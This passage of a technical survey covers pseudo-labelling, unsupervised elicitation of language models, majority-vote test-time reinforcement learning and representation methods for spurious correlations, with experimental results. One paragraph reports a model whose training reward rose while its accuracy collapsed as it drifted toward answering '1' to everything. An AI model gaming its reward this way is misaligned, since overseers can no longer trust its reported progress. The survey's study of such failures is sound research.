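Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on top of five frozen image models, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2, and used the weaker model of each pair as the teacher. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ, which contains face photographs in which age and sex are correlated, and ImageNet-9, in which objects are correlated with backgrounds. They built the fourth dataset, BG-COCO, by correlating cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. The original minority share is 5% in Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% in BFFHQ and zero in ImageNet-9.

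When the teacher was trained on balanced labelled data, students improved on it more as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on the original skewed data, students improved on it on all four datasets if the unlabelled data were equally skewed, but the gain shrank as the unlabelled minority share rose to 50%. This teacher stayed the same, so the students became less accurate as the gain shrank. Both patterns held for average accuracy and, on the three datasets with a defined worst group, for worst-group accuracy.

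### Why more balanced data can make the student worse

The likely reason is that a fixed teacher mislabels many of the added minority examples. Setting η_t to zero or one in the teacher's formula gives its error on each group separately. The teacher in the table that learned from 5% minority examples has an error of 2.05 on the majority and 20.05 on the minority, so raising the minority share of the unlabelled data adds more of the examples it labels worst.

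Chen and colleagues' 2020 theorem seems to support the opposite advice, which is to collect diverse unlabelled data where the spurious feature no longer follows the label. The coloured digits help to reconcile the two. Take again a teacher that makes mistakes only on green 2s and purple 4s. If it labels a share q of these minority digits correctly, and they make up a share m of the unlabelled data, shape agrees with a share 1 − m + mq of the pseudo-labels and colour with 1 − mq. The difference is

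m(2q − 1).

With q = 80%, raising m from 5% to 50% increases shape's lead over colour from 3 to 30 percentage points. With q = 40%, the same change increases colour's lead over shape from 1 to 10 points. A one-point lead is so small that a student trained on the skewed data may still learn shape if its pre-trained representation favours shape. Balanced data push the student much more strongly towards colour.

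This comparison of two rules is simplified, because a real student can also learn the teacher's mistakes in more detail, but it fits the conditions of both results. Chen and colleagues require a classifier that starts out fairly accurate on the target data, and their algorithm relabels the data as the classifier improves. In Liu and colleagues' experiments the teacher never changes, so a wrong pseudo-label stays wrong. In both cases, diverse unlabelled data help if the teacher is good enough, as the experiments with balanced labelled data show. If the labelled set is badly skewed, it may therefore be better to label some minority examples before collecting more unlabelled ones.

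### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know which examples belong to the minority. After the usual training, they keep only the unlabelled examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on their pseudo-labels. They also replace the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the student gives to the pseudo-label, with the generalised cross-entropy

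(1 − p^q) / q.

Here q is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the share q above. The usual loss heavily penalises a student for contradicting a pseudo-label, which is harmful if the pseudo-label is wrong. When p falls from 50% to 1%, the usual loss rises from 0.69 to 4.61, but the new loss with q = 0.7 rises only from 0.55 to 1.37.

They tested the remedy on 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and setting, and it improved average accuracy in 67 of them. In one setting the labelled data were skewed and the unlabelled data were balanced, and in the other it was the reverse. The table gives the mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

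| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | No defined worst group |

All three failures occurred with skewed labelled data and balanced unlabelled data. In that setting, choosing confident examples mattered more than the new loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4. The confident subset contained a smaller share of minority examples, so selecting it brought the unlabelled mix closer to the mix in the teacher's labelled data. Methods that select pseudo-labels for balance or diversity do the opposite, and they need a teacher that can label the rarer examples.

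### Labels that predict one another

Language models can sometimes do without a separate teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that a pre-trained model finds easy to predict from one another. Each input is a claim, for example that a given solution to a maths problem is correct, and the label is "true" or "false". The method scores a whole set of labels D by

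U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

For the first part, the researchers put all but one of the labelled examples into the model's prompt and read off the probability of the remaining label. The sum is high if the labels all seem to follow one concept that the model has learned. But it can also be high if every label is the same, so the second part subtracts a penalty for pairs of labels that break a simple rule. For instance, two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

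Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls, accept it with a probability that is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.
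5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then use the finished labels as examples in a prompt or as training data.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harmlessness. One pair consists of the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty and its reverse. The other pair compares writing correct code with cheating on its tests, again in both directions. Consistency allows exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these mix the concepts, for example by favouring honesty but also cheating. Of the other two, the model assigns a higher probability to the one that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless. The model's pre-training thus supplies the assumption needed to choose between the sets, which unlabelled data alone cannot provide.

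The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models that used labels from three sources. In the first column, the labels come from individual human annotators for the task of comparing chatbot answers and are the correct labels for the other tasks.

| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
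| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Human annotators labelled only 60% of the blog posts correctly, so human labels would have limited the ability that the method brought out. The errors in the ICM labels also did less damage than random errors. When Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the ICM labels, models that used them did substantially worse. Starting with all eight initial labels wrong reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

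They also used Claude 4 Sonnet and a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They trained a reward model, which scores answers, on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. It had to pick the better poem from each pair, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems or the task description revealed this preference, and the way the model already judges poems has nothing to do with the sun. As with the fully correlated digits, the inputs do not show which feature the user wants. ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model, meaning prominent among the ways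 it already has of sorting the inputs.

### How much of the result needs a search

Much simpler methods come close to these results. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested bootstrapping, which puts a model's first predictions into its next prompt as examples and repeats this once or twice. On Alpaca, even a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within one percentage point of that with correctly labelled examples. The model apparently needed little more than to see the format of the task. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training a model on its own first predictions, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on correct labels.

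Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct labels, nobody could have known when to stop. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also leaked information because it grouped answers that shared the same true label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others. With over ten times as many training examples, training on correct labels gained about ten points, whereas the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%.

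Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability (the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on). Bootstrapping approximately maximises coherence, and ICM maximises a variant in which every label depends on all the others. They prove that, among methods that penalise improbable sets of answers, the best worst-case guarantee comes from using the probabilities closest to those that generated the true answers. They argue that, for language tasks, a pre-trained model provides the closest approximation available. If so, whether these methods succeed should depend on how well the model's probabilities match the true ones.

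The difference between the two scores can matter when more than one concept fits. Suppose a model assigns 79% probability to two claims both being true, 19% to both being false, and 1% to each mixed case. Joint probability is about four times higher for "both true". But given one label, the model predicts the other with 99% probability under "both true" and 95% under "both false", so ICM's score is nearly the same for both. A high ICM score shows that the labels fit together, but it is only weak evidence of which concept they express.

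### When another feature is more salient than the truth

The benchmarks for these methods are unusually favourable because the classes are balanced, every item has an answer, and no feature is more prominent than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes these advantages one at a time. It tests Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, using methods that either prompt the model or fit a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations used to score truth.

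| Method | Labels | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Asks the model whether a claim is true |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own | Adds earlier predictions to the prompt as examples |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | None | Finds a direction that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim marked "yes" and the same claim marked "no" |
| Principal components (PCA) | None | Uses the direction along which those pairs differ most |
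| Easy-to-hard | Correct labels for an easy task | Fits a direction to simple true and false statements about which number is larger |

They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy at a much lower cost.

To create a misleading feature, Canavan and colleagues showed the model two solutions to a GSM8K maths problem and added that a professor had given the answer in one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within five points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and within two points when one was in a different tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion did the most harm because it was the most salient feature to the model.

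Features that occur naturally in text caused larger problems. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. For prompts about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions mostly matched political leaning, as they should. For prompts about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except the PCA ensembles matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness. For prompts about sexual explicitness in comments on news sites, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

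In earlier examples, a skewed training set made a network rely more on colour than on shape. Here the bias comes from pre-training, and it affects the pseudo-labels even though the misleading feature is uncorrelated with the right answer in the unlabelled data. Collecting unlabelled data without the correlation therefore does not prevent the problem.

### Rare classes and questions without answers

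The second challenge was class imbalance. Ctrl-Z is a dataset of computer command sequences, some of which download and run malicious software. The methods learned from unlabelled data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then ranked new sequences. When 99% or 100% were safe, no method that used the unlabelled data exceeded an AUC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use it, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

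Performance was already low with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features, such as answer length, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work. So class imbalance and salient features can be problems at the same time, and rebalancing the classes would solve only the first.

When every maths solution in the unlabelled set was wrong, the CCS and PCA probes did as well as with balanced data or better, but when every solution was right they did much worse. Canavan and colleagues found the first result surprising. Both probes first subtract the average activation for claims marked "yes" from those claims' activations, and do the same for claims marked "no". If every solution is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth.

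For the third challenge, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong solutions low, and opinions in between. They measured the share of the total score variance that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share is 50% if maths and politics have identical score distributions, and close to 100% if all opinions score near the middle of the maths scores. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well (AUC above 0.8).

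The methods failed in different ways. The CCS probe had partly learned to tell maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. A confidence threshold would not remove these pseudo-labels, because the model was about as confident in them as in its judgements of the maths.

### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. The first was to combine many probes, hoping that some would follow the truth even if the most salient one did not. They used 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. One version went through the probes in turn and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. The second was to add labels from the easy task, either as an extra term in the CCS loss or to weight each probe in an ensemble by how well it did on that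 task.

Neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only method to favour factual correctness over political leaning on LIAR, but they did not avoid toxicity in the news comments. If most probes share the same misleading feature, an agreement rule reinforces it. The easy labelled statements can help exclude a misleading feature, but only if that feature doesn't also predict the easy task's labels and the probe still works on the harder task. The large gap between the two models on the malicious commands shows that this transfer is uncertain.

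The tests did not include methods that retrain the whole model, and the mixture of maths and politics is artificial. More broadly, people would most want these methods for tasks where they cannot check the answers. High accuracy on GSM8K would be poor evidence that the method works on those tasks, and a failure there could go unnoticed.

### Majority votes as pseudo-labels

Since 2025, much of the work on self-labelling has moved to open-ended problems. In test-time reinforcement learning, a language model answers each unlabelled question many times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then rewards the responses that end in this answer. This is a form of hard pseudo-labelling that recomputes the labels at every step.

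Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ. Let B be 1 if ρ is below one half, so that the model's most probable answer is wrong, and 0 if it is above. Let V be the probability that a vote among m samples picks the less probable answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

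B + (1 − 2B)V, where V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

More samples shrink V but leave B unchanged. A majority vote among 101 samples is right about 98% of the time if ρ is 60%, and wrong about 98% of the time if ρ is 40%. The samples agree with each other equally often in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside information. Whether extra minority digits helped the student depended on the same threshold of one half.

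Their experiments show large gains and complete failures.

| Model | Test | Before training | After majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AMC (competition maths) | 46.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro, maths questions | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro, maths questions | 43.5% | Training collapsed |

Wang and colleagues propose making smaller updates on questions where the vote is close and keeping a memory of earlier unanimous answers. These changes prevented the last two failures, and the models reached final accuracies of 45.3% and 45.8%. Training still failed on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, where less than 1% of the same two models' initial answers were correct. The method addresses unstable votes but cannot correct a wrong majority.

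*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents a collapse in which a small Qwen3 model drifted towards answering "1" to every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1, while its training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. Random errors in the pseudo-labels would not all have favoured the same answer. The proposed remedy applies the reward only to the reasoning, not to the final answer, so that training cannot directly make a common answer more common.

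Average accuracy can also hide declines on individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed each question through training with three models. The models already solved 44.5% of the questions and continued to do so. They learned to solve only 0.7%, while their accuracy fell on 21.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on more than half of the questions even though average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Early in training, the right answer still won many of the votes on these questions, but once a wrong answer took the lead, it rarely lost it.

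The winning answers stop changing from step to step before accuracy visibly drops, which gives a warning that doesn't require labels. Lin and colleagues use this signal to reduce or skip updates on at-risk questions and to give a small reward to strong minority answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the share of deteriorating questions from 60.2% to 28.0%.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward they tested that was based on the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers. They proved that such rewards sharpen the model's initial preferences, much as entropy minimisation does for a classifier. The timing of collapse depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, not on engineering choices. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, even when all the initial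 majority answers were wrong.

Several successors try to correct a wrong majority with something other than more votes. *Dual Consensus* (2026) makes a copy of the model unlearn its dominant answer, then looks for an answer that both the copy and the original support. Its proof assumes that unlearning suppresses the wrong answer and preserves the right one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that pass a check with an external tool. This matters most for hard questions, where wrong majorities are much more common. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that using true labels for examples where the majority was wrong substantially reduced collapse. However, the researchers found those examples using known answers, which would be unavailable in practice.

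## Learning attribute-invariant representations from an unlabelled deployment set

Self-training changes the labels a network learns from, while invariance methods change its representation, the internal vector it uses to predict the class. If the vector for a coloured digit encodes its shape but not its colour, a classifier trained on purple 2s also recognises green 2s, even without labelled examples of them. The difficulty is removing colour while keeping shape when the target images have neither digit nor colour labels.

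### Making two datasets indistinguishable

The best-known approach is domain-adversarial training (Ganin et al., 2016). An encoder produces representations, and a discriminator predicts whether a representation came from the training set or the target data.

1. Encode a batch of training images and a batch of target images.
2. Update the discriminator so that it identifies the source of each representation more accurately.
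3. Update the encoder in the opposite direction, so that the discriminator does worse, and also so that a classifier can predict the training labels from the representation.
4. Repeat until the discriminator can only guess.

When the discriminator can no longer tell which dataset an image came from, the representation has the same distribution in both datasets. Suppose that half of the digits in each dataset are 2s, but that 70% of the training images and 50% of the target images are purple. Recording colour would help the discriminator, whereas recording only shape would not, so the encoder learns to drop colour.

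In the fully correlated training set, however, half of the images are purple and half are 2s, just as in the target data. A representation of colour alone therefore matches the two datasets as well as one of shape alone, so matching doesn't favour the shape rule over the colour rule. The discriminator also never sees a class label, so training 2s aren't guaranteed to be aligned with target 2s. Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023) point out in *Make the U in UDA Matter* that an encoder can meet the objective by aligning training 0s with target 1s and training 1s with target 0s. Even a correct alignment can damage prediction if the class proportions differ between the two datasets.

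Another kind of adversary predicts the attribute itself, using attribute labels in the training set. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why this fails when the training set is missing a combination of class and attribute. If it has no purple 4s, every 4 is green, so an adversary can partly predict the colour from the shape alone. The encoder can prevent this completely only by discarding the shape as well.

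### Matching support instead of frequencies

In *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022; revised under a new title in 2024), Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues use the missing combination as the learning signal. Their training set has labels for class and attribute but lacks at least one combination of the two, such as purple 4s. The target data, which they call the deployment set, contain every combination but have neither kind of label.

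The method samples both datasets in proportions that make the missing combination the only systematic difference between them. A discriminator can then recognise the deployment set only by its purple 4s. The encoder can remove that difference by giving purple 4s the same representation as green 4s, which means discarding the colour of 4s. This matches the support of the two datasets (the set of combinations that occur), regardless of how often each combination originally occurred.

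In *Adversarial Support Alignment*, Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022) also align supports without requiring equal frequencies. But their discriminator takes one input at a time, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the paper does not consider missing combinations of class and attribute.

### The network and its losses

The encoder has two outputs. The main one, z, should hold the class and everything else worth keeping. The other is a small slot for the attribute. In the two-colour experiments the slot is a single number and z has 127. Three further parts use these outputs:

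- A decoder reconstructs the image from z and the slot together.
- A linear predictor estimates the class from z. If the training set has more than one attribute value, the slot must also predict the attribute.
- A discriminator receives the z vectors of a whole set of images, called a bag, and predicts which dataset the bag came from.

The encoder minimises

L = R + λ_y·C + λ_s·A − λ_adv·D,

where R is the reconstruction error on both datasets, C and A are the errors in predicting class and attribute on the training set, D is the discriminator's error, and the λs are weights. The discriminator minimises D, so the two networks pull in opposite directions.

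R stops the encoder from defeating the discriminator by discarding all information about the input. It also makes the slot necessary, because the decoder has to reproduce a purple 4 in purple, and without a slot the colour would have to stay in z.

The discriminator judges bags of images because a single image gives little evidence of which dataset it came from. Purple 2s, green 2s and green 4s occur in both datasets, so a bag from the training set can be identified only by its lack of purple 4s. The discriminator computes a weighted average of the vectors in a bag, so the order of the images makes no difference, and it learns the weights. In the trained models, images from the combination missing from the training set got the largest weights.

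### One bag of coloured digits

Three rules govern the sampling.

1. A deployment bag contains every combination of class and attribute in equal numbers.
2. A training bag contains every class in equal numbers.
3. Within each class, a training bag contains every attribute value in equal numbers. If a combination is missing, another image of the same class takes its place.

The experiments with two digits used bags of 256, but four are enough to show what happens.

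| Deployment bag | Counterpart in the training bag |
|---|---|
| Purple 2 | Purple 2 |
| Green 2 | Green 2 |
| Purple 4 | Green 4 |
| Green 4 | Green 4 |

Early in training, z still encodes colour. The purple 4 has a vector unlike any in the training bag, so the discriminator learns to classify it as deployment. The next encoder update moves that vector to reduce the discriminator's confidence. The counts in the two bags match only if the purple 4 moves to the same place as the green 4. If it moved next to the purple 2 instead, the deployment bag would have two vectors there and the training bag only one. The colour information moves into the slot, where the decoder can still use it.

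The next table applies the same count to other things that z might record.

| What z records | Deployment bag | Training bag | Same counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | One of each combination | Purple 2, green 2, two green 4s | No |
| Colour only | 2 purple, 2 green | 1 purple, 3 green | No |
| Shape only | Two 2s, two 4s | Two 2s, two 4s | Yes |
| Shape, and colour for 2s only | Purple 2, green 2, two 4s | Purple 2, green 2, two 4s | Yes |

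The last row means that matching doesn't force z to remove the colour of 2s. This is harmless because the training set has labelled 2s in both colours, so a classifier can learn to recognise each kind.

The choice of substitute determines what the encoder learns to remove. If a second purple 2 replaced the missing purple 4, the training bag would have two digits of each colour but three 2s and one 4. The bags would then match in colour but differ in shape, so the encoder would learn to remove shape. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against this pairing.

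In plots of the representations from a successful run, the four combinations of digit and colour formed separate clusters after 450 training steps, and the purple 2s and purple 4s lay closer to each other than to the green digits of the same class. After 12,000 steps there were two clusters, one for each digit, with the colours mixed evenly in each. A linear classifier trained on z with the labelled data then makes the final predictions.

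### Balancing images that have no labels

The first sampling rule requires equal numbers of images from each combination, but the deployment images are unlabelled. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore cluster the deployment set first, with one cluster for each combination, and draw equally from every cluster. They don't need to know which combination each cluster represents, because the clusters only determine how often an image enters a bag. Assigning an image to the wrong cluster distorts the mix in the bags, but it doesn't give the image a wrong training label, as it would in self-training.

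Their clustering method ranks each image's features by value and treats two images as alike if the same few features, five for the digits, rank highest in both. It trains a network to put such pairs in one cluster. The missing combination is the hardest to cluster correctly because, unlike the others, it has no labelled training examples to provide supervision.

The number of clusters has to be known in advance. On the digits, the method did worse with six or eight clusters than with four, because the extra clusters mostly split up the missing combination. If purple 4s filled three of six clusters, they would make up half of each deployment bag and 4s overall would make up two thirds, so the discriminator could identify the bag from shape alone. For data about people, the researchers suggest that a census could supply the number of groups. They also warn that a clustering algorithm can miss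 a small group and pick out a larger but less meaningful one.

### What the two propositions prove

The first proposition concerns a perfect match. Let Π(a, y) be the attribute values that stand in for attribute a and class y in the training set. This is a itself if class y occurs with every attribute value there, and otherwise all the values with which it does occur. The condition is

p_train(z | attribute in Π(a, y), class y) = p_deployment(z | a, y) for every a and y.

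If it holds, then for every class that lacks some attribute value in the training set,

P(a | z, y) = 1/n,

where n is the number of attribute values. In other words, once the class is known, z gives no information about the attribute. This is class-conditional invariance, in which the representation has the same distribution for every attribute value within a class.

In the proof, purple 4s and green 4s in the deployment set must both match the green 4s in the training set, so they must match each other. Bayes' theorem then gives the result. The value 1/n also requires the colours to be equally common within each class. Otherwise the probability is the colour's share of that class, and z is still uninformative.

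The proposition assumes that the datasets differ only in how common each combination is, so a purple 4 must look the same in the deployment set as in later use. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that z is useful. A vector that is identical for every image satisfies the condition, so the other losses are needed to preserve the shape.

The second proposition, on clustering, assumes that the deployment representations form a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one for each combination. The mismatch between the datasets can then be estimated without labels, with an error bound that shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N deployment examples, so four times as much data roughly halves it. The mismatch is measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and these distances are summed over all combinations.

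The proof supports the practical method less strongly than it may seem to. It uses a specialised algorithm for fitting Gaussian mixtures, while the experiments use a neural network that compares rankings. The proof also relies on correctly assigning the fitted components to the combinations. It shows that a correct assignment exists, but not how to find it without labels.

### Results on digits

In the main digit experiment, the training set had no purple 4s, and the deployment set was also uneven, with purple 4s making up about 9% of it. Kehrenberg and colleagues compared three ways of drawing deployment bags: at random, from clusters, and from the true combinations. The true combinations are unavailable in practice, so that method serves as an upper bound. The table shows averages over 30 runs and the spread between runs.

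| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worse colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.5% ± 0.9 | 51.1% ± 1.2 |
| Support-matching, random bags | 98% ± 5 | 95% ± 9 |
| Support-matching, clustered bags | 99% ± 1 | 98.5% ± 1.7 |
| Support-matching, true combinations | 99.5% ± 0.2 | 99.4% ± 0.3 |

Ordinary training produced a model that classified nearly every purple digit as a 2. Two methods that reweight the training examples did no better, because reweighting cannot make up for a combination that is missing from the training data. The clustering was right for 96% of the images on average, and it helped mainly by preventing the occasional bad run.

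Random bags did surprisingly well, given that the method depends on balance. One likely reason is that 48% of the deployment digits were 2s, so even random bags had almost the same mix of shapes as the training bags.

Giving the discriminator whole bags of images was essential. When it received single images instead, with the same balanced sampling, the median accuracy on the worse colour was only slightly higher than with ordinary training.

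### Results on faces and census data

The CelebA experiments used real photographs. The model had to recognise smiling faces, the attribute was sex, and the researchers removed each of the four combinations of smiling and sex from the training set in turn. The table gives the accuracy for whichever sex the model did worse on, averaged over five runs. "Reweighting" is a method by Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss on the worst group, here using only the training set.

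| Missing from training | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Random bags | Clustered bags | True combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 77.1% | 84.8% | 88.3% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Smiling men | 78.0% | 82.8% | 86.9% | 86.3% | 90.2% |
| Unsmiling women | 73.2% | 80.8% | 85.4% | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| Unsmiling men | 68.7% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 89.0% |

With true combinations, support-matching came within two percentage points of a model trained on all the class and sex labels of the deployment set. Clustering was much less successful. It assigned only about 60% of the missing group correctly, and in three of the four cases it matched or did worse than random bags. As with the digits, random bags were close to balanced, because 48% of the deployment faces were smiling.

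The models remain weaker on the missing group, which these averages do not show. When smiling men were missing, the ordinary model's rate of recognising smiles in men was 51% of its rate for women. This ratio rose to 77% with clustered bags and 88% with true combinations.

GEORGE, the most similar competitor, also clusters the deployment set, but it uses the clusters as class labels for training. Its good runs were competitive, but for three of the four missing groups, one run in five did no better than guessing. This illustrates the advantage of using clusters only for sampling.

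The task on the Adult dataset is to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, as 30% of the men and 11% of the women do. Kehrenberg and colleagues removed all high-earning women from the training set. Clustering was about 70% accurate. Bags built from the true combinations gave the highest accuracy, followed by bags built from the clusters and then random bags. Results varied widely between runs for every method, which the researchers attribute to the data, since even a good model reaches only about 85% accuracy on it.

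The 2024 version adds NICO++, a dataset with 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, water or dim light, which makes 360 combinations. The training set left out every combination with fewer than 75 images. Support-matching classified 48% of the worst group correctly, compared with 44% for ordinary training, and average accuracy was about 87% for both. Random bags did as well as balanced ones, and so did bags based on group labels that were up to 60% wrong. But the deployment set had 50 images of every combination, so random bags were already nearly balanced. This makes NICO++ a weak test of how well the method tolerates poor clustering.

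### When an attribute value is wholly absent

The 2022 experiments also included a harder case, in which the training set contained only green digits. A training bag of four has two green 2s and two green 4s, and a deployment bag has one of each combination of digit and colour. The counts agree if purple 2s are grouped with green 2s and purple 4s with green 4s, but also if purple 2s are grouped with green 4s and purple 4s with green 2s. Both solutions classify every green digit correctly, and the discriminator can't distinguish them.

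The results reflected this ambiguity. Median accuracy on the worse colour was high, but the runs varied far more than before, and many failed badly. Reconstructed images from one failed run showed that the encoder had grouped purple 2s with green 4s. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that only the tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions favours the right grouping, and that nothing guarantees it. Better balancing made failures less frequent. On Adult, by contrast, removing all women from the training set made balancing less important. Clustered bags did almost as well as bags of true combinations, even though clustering accuracy was only 60%.

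The 2024 version excludes this case and requires every attribute value to occur somewhere in the training set. The fully correlated digits meet that requirement but have the same two-solution problem. Their training bag has two purple 2s and two green 4s, which match the deployment bag whether we compare shape or colour. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this extreme case intractable without more sources of data.

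### Null-sampling: attribute labels in the target data

One such source is a target dataset with attribute labels. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) used one in an earlier method, described in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*. They reason that attributes such as sex are often easier to obtain than class labels, for example from census data or electoral rolls. The table compares the requirements of this method, support-matching, and Yue and colleagues' invariant consistency learning.

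| | Support-matching | Null-sampling | Invariant consistency learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels, training set | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Attribute labels, target data | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Number of clusters | One per combination | No clustering | One per class |
| Fully correlated training set | Two solutions | Can be solved | Depends on how the target data cluster |

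Null-sampling first trains an encoder on the target data alone. An adversary tries to predict the attribute from the representation, and the encoder learns to prevent this. Class and attribute should be unrelated in the target data, so removing a digit's colour doesn't remove its shape. The trained encoder then converts the labelled training images, and any ordinary classifier can learn from the result. Even if every training 2 is purple and every 4 is green, the encoder has already learned from the attribute labels to remove colour.

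The encoder never sees a class label, so something else has to preserve the shape. Kehrenberg and colleagues use an invertible network, whose output determines the input exactly. It splits its output into two parts,

z = [z_u, z_b],

where z_b takes up the attribute and z_u everything else. Since the network loses nothing, any information about shape that isn't in z_b must be in z_u. The researchers recommend making z_b as small as possible while still large enough for the attribute, so that it has no room for the class.

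Null-sampling itself is the step that makes the result visible. Setting z_b to zero and running the network backwards gives an image without the attribute:

x_u = f⁻¹([z_u, 0]).

For the digits, these images keep the shape and lose almost all of the colour. When the attribute is sex, the skin tone of the faces sometimes changes too, because the two are correlated in CelebA. Such side effects can be seen in the images but would be hard to find in a list of numbers.

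They compared the invertible network with an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it from the compressed version plus the attribute label. Each of the ten digits had its own colour in the training set and random colours in the test set. The autoencoder was slightly better when every colour was a fixed shade, but it got worse as the shades varied more. A label such as "purple" doesn't specify the exact shade, so the compressed version had to store some colour information for the reconstruction to be accurate. The invertible network did about equally well throughout.

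On CelebA, they trained classifiers for smiling and for high cheekbones on sets in which sex and class were perfectly correlated. The invertible network was more accurate than the baselines and had a smaller difference between the sexes in how often it predicted "yes". When the training set was only mildly biased, the network still reduced that difference, but accuracy was slightly lower.

### Invariant consistency learning

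Yue and colleagues propose invariant consistency learning (ICON), which needs no attribute labels or adversary. It divides the target data into as many clusters as there are classes, then trains a classifier to agree with both the training labels and the target clusters. If the target digits cluster by shape, a classifier that relies on colour splits both clusters, so it can't agree with them.

Cluster numbers don't correspond to class names, so the method compares pairs of images. Let f(x) be the list of class probabilities that the classifier gives to image x. The similarity of two predictions is

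s = f(x₁) · f(x₂),

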